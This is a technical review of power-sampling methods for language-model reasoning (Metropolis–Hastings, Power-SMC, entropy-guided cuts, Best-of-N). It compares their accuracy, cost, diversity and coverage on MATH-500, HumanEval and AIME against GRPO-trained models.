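The faster sampler scored 75.8% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 70.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, about the same as the original sampler. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B it took 0.22 minutes per question, compared with 2.5 for the original. With Qwen2.5-32B it scored 74.8% at 0.36 minutes per question, and the original scored 73.8% at 4.1 minutes. The paper has no RL version of Qwen2.5-32B to compare against.

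HumanEval is again the exception. *Scalable Power Sampling* reports 75.6% on Qwen2.5-7B, against 62.2% for the original sampler, and 79.3% against 56.7% on the 32B model. Two methods that drew from the same distribution would have the same expected score, so either at least one of them was not sampling from the target distribution or the evaluations differed. When Felix Zhou and colleagues implemented the lookahead method, it scored 66.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 66.8% for the original sampler.

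In the same paper, the method raised the MATH-500 accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had already been trained with GRPO, from 49.2% to 50.2%. It raised the accuracy of the version without RL from 36.2% to 46.4%. The smaller gain after RL fits the idea that GRPO had already done most of the available sharpening.

### Growing many answers at once

Azizi and colleagues followed in February with Power-SMC, a sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) method. It grows 64 partial answers side by side, each with a weight:

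1. Extend every partial answer by one token, sampled at temperature $1/\alpha$.
2. Multiply each weight by $\sum_v p(v\mid\text{text so far})^\alpha$, the per-token factor from the Metropolis–Hastings acceptance ratio.
3. Every 64 tokens, rescale the weights $W_i$ to sum to one and compute the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i W_i^2$.
4. If this is below 32, copy the answers with large weights, drop those with small ones, and make all weights equal again.
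5. At the end, return one answer, drawn in proportion to the weights.

For example, four partial answers weighted 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1.9. This is less than half the number of partial answers, so the method would resample.

When the method draws a token $v$ from a distribution $q$, it multiplies the answer's weight by $p(v)^\alpha/q(v)$. Azizi and colleagues prove that, among rules that do not look ahead, only sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$, as in step 1, makes this factor the same whichever token is drawn. The weights of different answers still drift apart because some answers contain more uncertain stretches than others. To keep a few answers from dominating too early, the method raises the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. In one test on MATH-500, accuracy was 76.2% with this ramp, 74.0% without it, and 72.6% with the ramp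 but no resampling.

Power-SMC scored 76.1% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 71.5% with Qwen2.5-7B. Across four models, it took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling on that benchmark, while the original sampler took 16 to 28 times as long.

Azizi and colleagues also report a 22-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-7B, 78.1% to 56.1%. Much of that lead could come from a difference in evaluation. Their GRPO score is identical to Karan and Du's, but they report 64.0% for ordinary sampling from the base model, almost double Karan and Du's 32.9%.

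### Cutting where the model is uncertain

In May, Felix Zhou and colleagues kept the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm and changed only where it cuts the text. Let $h_t$ be the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at position $t$. Their sampler chooses position $m$ with probability proportional to

$$\max(0,\ h_m-h_{m-1})^{\beta},\qquad \beta=4,$$

so a position where entropy jumps twice as much is 16 times as likely to become the cut. They use the jump rather than the entropy itself because entropy tends to stay high for several tokens after a decision, and the best place to reconsider is where it first rises. The old and new texts can give the same cut different probabilities, so the acceptance rule includes their ratio, which keeps the target distribution unchanged. The model computes the entropies anyway, so choosing the cuts costs nothing extra.

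The change has a theoretical motivation. In the idealised tree of solutions on which uniform cuts mix slowly, suppose each route contains $k$ decisions, entropy jumps by the same amount at every decision and nowhere else, and the subtrees after each decision have the same shape. Suppose also that the routes' target probabilities, and the proposal's probabilities, are within a factor $e^\eta$ of uniform in the relevant direction. The mixing time is then at most about

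$$e^{2\eta}\,k\,\log(1/\varepsilon).$$

The proof relies on cuts at the first decision, which happen with probability $1/k$ and let the sampler redraw the entire route. Each step therefore produces a fresh draw from the target with probability at least $e^{-2\eta}/k$. This bound does not depend on the length of the answer.

With five decisions and $\eta=0$, ten steps bring the chain within a total variation distance of 0.11 of the target. With $\eta=1$, the theorem guarantees only a distance of at most 0.76 after ten steps. Real traces differ in probability by far more than a factor of $e$, so the theorem supports cutting at decisions but does not guarantee that ten steps are enough.

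In practice, the gain depends on the model. These are averages over eight runs on MATH-500 and HumanEval, and 64 on AIME 2026:

| Model and cuts | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, uniform | 73.1 | 59.8 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy | 79.0 | 59.9 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, uniform | 67.4 | 66.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entropy | 71.9 | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, uniform | 79.5 | 75.8 | 9.5 |
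| Qwen3-8B-Base, entropy | 80.2 | 79.3 | 10.3 |

Felix Zhou and colleagues ran significance tests for the first and last of these models. Entropy cuts were significantly better than uniform ones in two of the six comparisons: MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and HumanEval with Qwen3-8B-Base. In the first of these, entropy cuts scored 79.0%, slightly above the 78.5% that Karan and Du measured for GRPO. In Zhou and colleagues' own implementations, Power-SMC and the lookahead method scored 78.9% and 78.2%. So on this one model and benchmark, three quite different samplers roughly match RL. On Qwen2.5-7B, none of them reaches GRPO's 74.0%.

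Guo and colleagues used entropy more aggressively in June, giving up some exactness for speed. Their method, Entropy-Guided Power Sampling, skips any block in which no token's entropy exceeds a threshold. In the remaining blocks it restarts from just before a high-entropy token and generates five replacements in parallel. Each replacement $j$ gets a weight $w_j$, its usual Metropolis–Hastings ratio against the current text, and the method picks one in proportion to these weights. With $W$ for their sum, it accepts the chosen one with probability

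$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{W}{W-w_j+1}\right).$$

If the weights sum to 3 and the method picks a replacement with weight 0.2, it accepts with probability $3/3.8=0.79$.

The global version can restart anywhere in the text, while the faster local version can restart only within the current block. Neither samples exactly from the power distribution, even in the long run, because the acceptance rule doesn't correct for uneven cut positions and skipped blocks get no revision of their own. When Guo and colleagues measured the likelihood of the answers, they could not distinguish the local version from the original sampler, but the global version favoured likelier answers.

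Their headline scores on Qwen2.5-Math-7B are 75.8% on MATH-500 and 42.4% on GPQA, but these come from the best of four thresholds in a single run. Over eight runs, the global version averaged 35.7% on GPQA at the threshold that had produced 42.4%. On MATH-500, with thresholds in the recommended range, it averaged 74.4% to 74.6% and was 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast as the original sampler. The local version averaged 73.0% to 73.8% and was 3.5 to 3.8 times as fast. On HumanEval, the local version was more than nine times as fast with no clear change in accuracy.

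### Speed and total computation

Much of this speed comes from generating text in parallel, and the total amount generated can increase. For an answer of average length on MATH-500, the original sampler generates roughly 15 tokens for every one it keeps, while Power-SMC generates 64. The lookahead method runs eight rollouts from each of eight candidates, so it also generates at least about 64 if the rollouts are as long as the block it keeps. Guo and colleagues count about 26 for their local version and 77 to 89 for their global one.

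A graphics processor with spare capacity can generate 64 short answers in little more time than one, so a single user sees a large speed-up. A provider whose processors are already full of other requests would need more processor time for most of the extra tokens. The published speed-ups are mostly about latency, which is the right measure for the single user. The right measure for the provider is total computation.

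According to Karan and Du, power sampling on a set of questions generates about as many tokens as one epoch of GRPO on equally many questions, with eight answers each. Training happens once, but power sampling needs extra compute for every question. One epoch over MATH's 7,500 training problems with 16 answers each produces 120,000 answers. If power sampling generates 15 tokens for each one it keeps, it produces the equivalent of 14 extra answers per question and matches that epoch after roughly 8,600 questions. Parameter updates and further epochs would raise the break-even point, but a busy service would still pass it quickly. Sampling makes more economic sense for someone with few questions, or with a task that has no checker.

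### Training the sharpening into the model

A third option is to train a model to imitate the power distribution, so that the sharpening is done only once. In self-distillation, a sampler generates sharpened traces and the model learns to predict them. RL can train toward the same distribution by using the base model's own log-probability as the reward, so it needs no checker. If the training objective subtracts $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model (a measure of how far the new distribution has moved), the optimal model is $p(x)^{1+1/\lambda}$, rescaled. Setting $\lambda=1/3$ gives $\alpha=4$. Tomihari and Sato connect the power distribution to both of these methods. The trained model answers at ordinary speed, but this approach loses the advantage of leaving the parameters unchanged. It needs a set of training questions, it can change behaviour on unrelated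 tasks, and the user can no longer choose a different exponent for each request.

### A test against stronger RL models

The comparisons so far mostly use the GRPO models from Karan and Du's study. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared the original sampler with RL models they had trained themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17k, a larger set of competition problems. They averaged results for ordinary and power sampling over eight runs and ran greedy decoding once.

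| Benchmark and model | Greedy | Temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
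| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 17.7%, 19.2% and 26.7% of the RL gain for the three models. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement over greedy decoding, which needs only one pass. The individual AIME rows are noisy, especially for the single greedy run. Across all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the 4B model scored 11.7% with greedy decoding, 10.9% with power sampling and 9.9% with ordinary sampling, while the RL model scored 19.3%.

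On AIME, power sampling also increased the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. The power distribution may encourage these failures. Once a model starts repeating a passage, each further token is almost certain, so repetition barely lowers the response's probability, while difficult reasoning lowers it at every uncertain step. However, these failures cannot account for much of the accuracy gap with RL. If the additional 10% of responses without a final answer had been right as often as ordinary ones, accuracy would have risen by only about one point.

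### Why the two studies disagree

A recovery of 87% and one of 18% look incompatible, but the studies measured the gain from different starting points. Karan and Du sampled from the base model at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues used temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, which already sharpens the distribution. Felix Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH-500, which makes it possible to see the effect on a single model:

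| Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH-500 | Felix Zhou and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 58.5 (temperature 1) | 76.0 (temperature 0.6) |
| Stronger token-level sharpening | 77.3 (low temperature) | 74.6 (greedy) |
| Power sampling, uniform cuts | 79.5 | 78.5 |

The two groups' power-sampling scores are within a point of each other, but their baselines differ by 17.5 points. If Zhang and colleagues' results were measured from the other group's baseline of 58.5%, power sampling would recover about 65% of their RL gain instead of 19%.

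The baseline only partly explains the difference between the two sets of results. With low-temperature sampling as the baseline, power sampling in Karan and Du's results still recovers 61% of the remaining gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 70% on Qwen2.5-7B. The gap between power sampling and RL, which doesn't depend on the baseline, also differs. It is 3.7 and 3.4 points on MATH-500 for Karan and Du's Qwen models, but 10 to 11 points for Zhang and colleagues' three models.

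Part of this comes from the base models. In Felix Zhou and colleagues' tests, which used the same software throughout, the original sampler beat low-temperature sampling by about five points on both Qwen2.5 models but by two on Qwen3-8B-Base. The RL models probably matter more. Zhang and colleagues trained on more varied problems and let the model write up to 8,192 tokens, while Karan and Du's GRPO version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 671 tokens on MATH-500, hardly more than the base model's 600.

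Zhang and colleagues' higher length limit also changed the sampler. They kept the 16 blocks and the ten proposals per block, but each block grew from 192 tokens to 512, so a 679-token answer gets 20 proposals instead of 40. This could have lowered accuracy, though probably not by much on MATH-500, since Felix Zhou and colleagues used the shorter blocks and scored only one point higher.

On AIME the difference in length is more important. Zhang and colleagues' 4B base model averaged 3,248 tokens per answer. Its RL version averaged 6,504, more than twice Karan and Du's limit. RL trained the model to write longer solutions because they were more often correct. The power distribution includes no reward for correct answers, and it favors short traces even when the model would have caught a mistake by writing more.

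## Diversity and coverage of power-sampled answers

The second claim for sampling is that it keeps the variety of answers that RL loses. Under exact sampling this cannot be entirely true, because the power distribution always gives less varied traces than the base model. The entropy of the power distribution is

$$H(\pi_\alpha)=-\sum_x\pi_\alpha(x)\log\pi_\alpha(x)=\log Z_\alpha-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha[\log p(x)],$$

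where $\mathbb{E}_\alpha$ is the average over traces from $\pi_\alpha$. The derivative of $\log Z_\alpha$ with respect to $\alpha$ is $\mathbb{E}_\alpha[\log p(x)]$. This cancels one of the two terms that come from differentiating the product, which leaves

$$\frac{dH}{d\alpha}=-\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_\alpha[\log p(x)].$$

A variance is never negative, so entropy falls as $\alpha$ rises unless every possible trace is equally likely.

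This result applies to whole traces, including their wording, and the variety of final answers can increase instead. Suppose one answer has 90% probability, split equally among ten wordings, and a second answer has 10%, all in a single wording. At $\alpha=4$ the second answer's share rises to 13%, so the answers become slightly more balanced even though the traces become less varied.

### Two cases with opposite effects on coverage

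Coverage depends on the total probability of correct traces, which sharpening can raise or lower. Suppose that on one problem a single wrong trace has a probability of 0.30, the only correct trace has 0.05, and another 65,000 wrong traces share the remaining 0.65 equally. The most likely wrong trace starts out six times as likely as the correct one, and sharpening with $\alpha=4$ makes it 1,296 times as likely.

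| $\alpha$ | Correct mass | pass@16 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 5.0% | 56.0% | 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 6.3% | 64.7% | 99.98% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 35.5% | 97.0% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 1.2% | 9.4% |

The base model needs 14 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem, while exact power sampling at $\alpha=4$ would need about 900. Milder sharpening at $\alpha=1.5$ helps, however, because the thousands of unlikely wrong traces lose almost all of their probability, and the correct trace gains more from this than it loses to the most likely wrong trace.

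In the second case, the correct trace is the likeliest, with a probability of 0.02, and 98 wrong traces have 0.01 each. At $\alpha=4$, the probability of the correct trace rises to 14%, and pass@16 rises from 28% to 91%. Entropy still falls, from the equivalent of about 99 equally likely traces to 77. In general, slightly more sharpening raises the total probability of correct traces when they have a higher average log-probability than wrong ones.

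A benchmark contains problems of both kinds. If half were like the first case and half like the second, the average scores would be:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Power distribution, $\alpha=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 7.1% |
| 16 | 41.8% | 46.2% |
| 128 | 96.2% | 54.7% |

Yue and colleagues found the same crossover for RL, but here it occurs without any training. An experiment that stopped at 16 attempts would not show it.

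### Measured pass@k curves

Karan and Du plotted pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using a separate run of their sampler for each answer. On MATH-500, GRPO scores higher at k = 1, but power sampling scores higher at every larger k. Power sampling also stays above the base model until their curves meet at large k. The GPQA curves look similar, but guessing makes them uninformative.

The power-sampling curve for HumanEval uses $\alpha=1.67$ instead of the usual $\alpha=4$ because the lower value gave slightly better results at small k. The curve therefore does not show how $\alpha=4$ affects coverage in code. GRPO lost less coverage on this benchmark and stayed above the base model until k=16.

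Later samplers gave similar curves. Azizi and colleagues drew up to 16 independent answers per MATH-500 problem from the same model. Power-SMC and the original sampler both reached about 98%, while GRPO levelled off near 90% after seven or eight attempts. *Scalable Power Sampling* also used up to 16 independent answers, and its lookahead method beat the base model at one, two and four attempts and stayed close to it from eight onwards. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a variant in which a one-billion-parameter model drafts tokens for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Power sampling raised single-attempt accuracy by 10%, and pass@k was at least as high as the larger model's own at all other values of k tested.

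These curves are good evidence that power sampling covers more of MATH-500 than the particular GRPO model Karan and Du used, but weaker evidence that it keeps all of the base model's coverage. At 98%, only ten of the 500 problems remain unsolved, so two curves that meet there could still differ on harder problems. The 98% figure is also surprisingly high. In the overtraining experiment described earlier, the same base model solved only 96.2% of the problems with 256 attempts, so the studies probably used different prompts or answer checks.

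The plots by Karan and Du and by Azizi and colleagues don't include low-temperature sampling, which achieves most of power sampling's accuracy with no extra compute. They therefore don't show whether sharpening the distribution over whole traces preserves more coverage than sharpening each token's distribution separately.

The comparisons also give each method the same number of answers rather than the same amount of computation. Sixteen answers from the original sampler require about as many tokens as 240 ordinary samples, and 16 from Power-SMC require about as many as 1,024. Someone with a reliable checker could use those tokens for additional ordinary samples instead. In the second worked case, which favours sharpening, 16 exact power samples include a correct answer 91% of the time, but 240 ordinary samples include one 99% of the time.

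Pass@k does not measure how many different methods the correct answers use, so the two samplers' matching curves do not confirm that they are equally diverse, although Azizi and colleagues interpret them that way. Karan and Du's plot of likelihoods doesn't show how diverse the answers are either, because it pools answers to different MATH-500 problems. Some of the spread comes from differences between problems rather than variety among answers to the same one.

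### Two less favourable counts

Zhang and colleagues ran the original power sampler with eight seeds on MATH-500, using Qwen3-4B-Base. It solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, while eight ordinary samples at temperature 0.6 solved 408. Power sampling alone solved two problems, and ordinary sampling alone solved ten. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so this is moderate evidence of a small loss of coverage.

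Average accuracy still rose because power sampling succeeded more consistently. On the problems it solved at least once, it was right in an average of 7.3 of the eight runs, compared with 7.0 for ordinary sampling. RL likewise shows higher reliability, but slightly narrower coverage over many attempts.

The comparison with RL also gives a different result here. Zhang and colleagues' RL model solved 84.4% of MATH-500 on a single attempt, more than power sampling solved in eight attempts. With 16 attempts, it reached 94.7%, compared with 82.9% for the base model. The base model's score rose by only about 12 points between one attempt and 16, which is unusually little for this benchmark. Some of its failures may therefore have been systematic, such as answers in a format that the checker could not read. RL could fix such failures, but more attempts or sharpening would do little about them.

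On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the team tested a variant that makes changes only where a small predictor estimates that RL would alter the next-token probabilities most. Its single-attempt accuracy was close to that of ordinary sampling (9.8% versus 10.0%), but with 16 attempts per problem it solved 29 problems, while ordinary sampling solved 36. This suggests a larger loss of coverage on hard problems, though the standard sampler may not show the same loss because it lacks this restriction.

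All of these experiments used samplers that probably had not converged, which can itself preserve variety. Each run starts from a fresh low-temperature draft, and if the run ends while its output still depends on that draft, some of the differences between drafts survive in the final answers.

Talwar and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate the power distribution, then sampling from the fine-tuned model as usual. On MATH-500, pass@k fell as they raised $\alpha$ towards 4, but at $\alpha=1.5$ and large k it was higher than the original model's. They conclude that mild sharpening brings out knowledge that is in the model but rarely appears in its answers.

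The first worked case gives a simpler explanation for the same pattern. Mild sharpening removes many unlikely wrong traces before the most likely wrong one dominates. Answer length may also have contributed. The experiment cut answers off at 1,564 tokens, and a sharpened model tends to write shorter answers, so more of them may have finished within the limit.

Talwar and colleagues also plotted a much lower pass@k curve for Power-SMC. They took its answers from the weighted candidates of a single run, and resampling makes many of those candidates near-copies. Azizi and colleagues used a separate run for each answer, so the two results do not conflict. In practice, 64 candidates from one run are not equivalent to 64 independent attempts.

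### Why majority voting can get worse

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. Without a checker, people often use majority voting, also called self-consistency, which means drawing several traces, grouping them by final answer and returning the answer with the most traces. For this to work, the correct answer must be more probable than any single wrong answer, which can be true even when its own probability is low.

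Suppose three correct traces each have probability 0.08 and lead to the same answer. One wrong trace has probability 0.11, and the rest of the probability is spread over a very large number of unlikely traces with different wrong answers.

| | Correct answer | Leading wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24% | 11% |
| Power distribution, $\alpha=4$ | 46% | 54% |

Sharpening the base model's distribution almost doubles single-attempt accuracy and raises pass@8 from 89% to 99%. But it would also change the result of a vote among many traces from the correct answer to the wrong one. The power distribution sharpens each trace's probability separately, so an answer reached by several moderately likely traces ends up less probable than one reached by a single very likely trace.

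Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, looked for this effect in three models of four to nine billion parameters, using 498 olympiad-level mathematics problems from LiveAoPSBench and 503 university-level questions from PHYSICS. They drew eight ordinary traces per problem at temperature 1 and counted the votes in several ways. For the power version, they weighted each of the same eight traces in proportion to $p(x)^{\alpha-1}$, with $\alpha=4$, rather than drawing new samples.

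| Benchmark and model | One trace | Equal votes | Power weights | SoftSat weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveAoPSBench, Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| PHYSICS, Nemotron-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| PHYSICS, Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| PHYSICS, Ministral-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

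Power weights did worse than equal votes in all six rows, by up to 18.5 points. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark where voting is based on similarity between programs, power weights improved two models by about 1.5 points each and made Nemotron worse by a similar amount.

We can learn less about true power samples from these results than the worked example suggests. One trace usually has nearly all the weight, as is generally the case with weighted draws from the base model, so the most likely of the eight traces effectively decides the vote.

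The study's averages support this reading. In one LiveAoPSBench setting, power weights raised the correct mass from 0.433 to 0.464, but the correct answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072. If a single answer had all the weight on every problem, this lead would be 1 when that answer was correct and −1 when it was wrong. The average would then be $2\times0.464-1=-0.072$, which matches the reported figure. The correct mass of 0.464 also matches Ministral's voting score of 46.4%.

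The experiment is thus close to a comparison between majority voting and picking the most likely of eight traces. For Ministral on LiveAoPSBench, picking the most likely trace improved accuracy by about three points over an average trace, while majority voting improved it by about seven. For Nemotron, the most likely trace did worse than a randomly drawn one, possibly because total probability favours traces that stop early.

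Fresh power samples would still give eight separate votes, so they might lose less. Yang and colleagues tested the weighting shortcut on 1,118 questions from MoreHopQA, which requires combining several facts. They ran Power-SMC eight times per question and took a vote, then compared the result with a weighted vote among the eight final candidates of a single run. The two procedures agreed on 1,113 questions. But the weights in this test came from Power-SMC candidates rather than ordinary traces, and accuracy was about 91%, so most questions were too easy to reveal a difference. The failure is certain in cases like the worked example, but it is unclear how often it happens with real power samples.

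### Unequal sharpening and a proposed remedy

Yang and colleagues identify a second problem, which is that the same exponent changes some problems far more than others. For $\alpha$ slightly above 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the power distribution from the base model is approximately

$$\frac{(\alpha-1)^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p[\log p(x)].$$

If the log-probabilities of traces have a standard deviation of 2 on one problem and 20 on another, the same small amount of sharpening moves the second distribution about 100 times as far as the first. This kind of variance also determines how fast entropy falls, so a fixed $\alpha$ removes very little variety from the traces for some problems and almost all of it for others.

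Their remedy, Relative-Rank SoftSat, replaces the size of the likelihood differences with their order:

1. Draw $N$ ordinary traces and give each a rank $u$, the share of the $N$ traces that are no more likely than it is.
2. Compute the gain $1-(1-\min\{u/m,1\})^2$, which rises with rank and stops rising once $u$ reaches $m$.
3. Take the exponential of $\beta$ times the gain as the trace's weight, then rescale and limit the weights so that their average is 1.
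4. Add up the weights for each final answer and return the answer with the highest total.

The experiments use $m=0.75$, $\beta=1$ and a lower limit of 0.75 on the weights. With eight traces of different likelihood, the weights range from 0.75 for the two least likely traces to about 1.15 for the three most likely. The method is therefore close to ordinary majority voting, and changes the result mostly when the vote is tied or nearly tied.

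Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, SoftSat beat equal votes in five, tied in one and lost in three, with differences of at most 1.5 points. It avoids the large losses by applying almost no sharpening. A larger pool of traces seems to allow more sharpening. For Ministral on BigCodeBench, the best value of $\beta$ rose from 0.25 with four traces to 2 with 32.

### Variety of solution strategies

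The closest thing to a direct count of different methods comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PowerFlow*. PowerFlow trains a model to imitate the power distribution without a checker. Imitating it directly made answers collapse to a few tokens, so the training objective changes the target to

$$\pi(x)\propto p(x)^\alpha e^{-\lambda |x|},$$

where $|x|$ is the length of the trace and the model learns a value of $\lambda$ for each question. A negative $\lambda$ favours longer answers and can offset the power distribution's preference for short ones. The objective also penalises answers in the wrong format.

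On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PowerFlow with $\alpha=4$ averaged 42.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 42.4% for GRPO and 39.8% for Karan and Du's sampler. Formatting may account for some of PowerFlow's advantage over the sampler. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PowerFlow gained 13 points over the base model, and training with the format penalty but no sharpening gained nine.

To measure diversity, the team sampled 16 independent answers per problem on AIME 2024 and 2025 and used another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to count the distinct strategies among them. PowerFlow scored 4.05, GRPO 3.93, and EMPO, a training method that rewards agreement in meaning among a model's answers, 3.80. The gap between PowerFlow and GRPO is small, and without a base-model score, the comparison can't show how much variety either method lost. Most of the answers were also wrong, since none of the PowerFlow models averaged more than 20%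 on either year's AIME. The scores therefore mostly reflect variety among failed attempts rather than different ways of solving a problem.

PowerFlow's coverage results show no advantage over RL. Chen and colleagues report that its pass@k curve stays close to GRPO's on OlympiadBench, whereas Karan and Du's sampler was well above GRPO on MATH-500. One reason may be that Chen and colleagues' GRPO baseline used a modified clipping rule that encourages exploration. Another may be that PowerFlow, like Talwar and colleagues' model, is trained to imitate the target, while Karan and Du's sampler makes only ten proposals per block.

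The same training can also flatten a distribution. With $\alpha=0.5$, instruction-tuned models wrote more diverse poems, stories and jokes, and a model judge rated the writing higher. Diversity here is the average difference in meaning among 30 responses to the same prompt, as measured by a text-embedding model.

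## Whether the gains come from the power distribution or from picking likely answers

Power samplers improve accuracy even though they probably do not reach the power distribution in a practical number of steps. In October 2026, Talwar and colleagues argued that this is because the samplers work by searching for likely text, and that the power distribution itself has little to do with their success. If so, a cruder method that just keeps the likeliest text should do about as well, and matching the power distribution more closely should not reliably raise accuracy.

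### How the samplers behave on a realistic budget

Talwar and colleagues ran the Metropolis–Hastings sampler for 400 steps and compared it with a hill climber, a version of the sampler that ignores the proposal terms and judges each new text only by its likelihood. As $\alpha$ rose, the sampler behaved more like the hill climber. Nearly every proposal it accepted was more likely than the current text, and it then settled on one answer.

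It is less clear how far this applies to Karan and Du's own settings, because the proposal term depends on the proposal temperature. If the base model generates the proposals at temperature 1, the proposal term is $p(x)/p(x')$, which at $\alpha=4$ offsets only a quarter of the likelihood term on a log scale. At Karan and Du's temperature of 1/4, the two terms can be similar in size, as in the "Factor" and "Expand" example, where they were 0.48 and 0.40. A chain may also stop moving because it has converged, if the target puts nearly all its probability on a few traces.

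The lookahead method's average over rollouts can depend almost entirely on the likeliest one. Talwar and colleagues put the differences between rollouts at hundreds in natural log-probability, in which case the sampler in effect picks the block with the likeliest rollout. One result in *Scalable Power Sampling* suggests that one candidate does not always get nearly all the probability. If it did, the jackknife correction would never change the choice, but leaving the correction out lowered accuracy.

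At $\alpha=4$, Talwar and colleagues found that Power-SMC's effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each reset. The 64 final answers began with only six distinct prefixes. Azizi and colleagues had measured a milder version of this problem on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their effective sample size at the first check averaged 27.5 when the exponent rose gradually and 14.5 when it didn't, and a typical resampling kept about 14 of the 64 partial answers.

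Losing candidates would matter less if the remaining ones were representative of the target distribution. A better test is whether increasing the exponent $\alpha$ produces likelier answers, as it should. On one MATH-500 question, Power-SMC's answers had nearly the same likelihood at $\alpha=1.5$, 2 and 4. But if these answers came from one run per exponent, as the narrow range of likelihoods suggests, the comparison rests on a few independent answers to a single question.

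### Best-of-N as a rival explanation

Best-of-N draws $N$ complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score, here the base model's own likelihood. Talwar and colleagues drew the answers at temperature 1/4 and scored them in two ways, by total log-probability and by average log-probability per token. They also built a version with resampling:

1. Write 16 partial answers in parallel at low temperature.
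2. After every 64 tokens, keep the four with the highest total log-probability.
3. Copy these four to restore the population to 16, and continue.

| Method | MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500, Phi-3.5-mini | GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPQA, Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 | 28.6 | 35.9 | 29.1 |
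| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 | 31.4 | 35.1 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 35.8 | 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, total | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 | 32.2 | 36.5 | 28.6 |
| Best-of-N, per token | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 | 32.2 | 36.5 | 28.7 |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 | 32.6 | 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 | collapsed | 41.0 | 29.2 |

On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC scored 7.5 points higher than low-temperature sampling, and Best-of-N with resampling scored 6.9 points higher. On Phi, the gains were 4.9 and 3.9 points. Best-of-N with resampling used 16 candidates, compared with the 64 that Power-SMC normally uses, and its selection rule is not designed to follow the power distribution.

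This is good evidence that Power-SMC's exact weights matter little on MATH-500, but weaker evidence that the sampler does no more than plain Best-of-N, because the version with resampling differs from Power-SMC mainly in how it chooses which texts to copy. Plain Best-of-N did clearly worse on Qwen2.5-7B, as other groups had already found. Azizi and colleagues scored 67.0% on MATH-500 by taking the most likely of 64 answers from that model, 4.5 points below Power-SMC. *Scalable Power Sampling* reports 65.0% for the most likely of 32, almost six points below the lookahead method.

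Talwar and colleagues did not include coding tasks in their tests, and plain Best-of-N looks even worse on those. In Azizi and colleagues' HumanEval results for Qwen2.5-7B, plain Best-of-N scored 65.9%, six points below low-temperature sampling and 12 below Power-SMC. Talwar and colleagues also measured accuracy for only one of the three samplers they criticise, so their case against the other two relies on the diagnostics.

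The methods rank differently on GPQA. Best-of-N with resampling did worse than low-temperature sampling on all three models, and Power-SMC was within 1.5 points of low-temperature sampling on each. With 198 questions, differences of this size are mostly noise, but none of these selection methods shows a clear benefit there.

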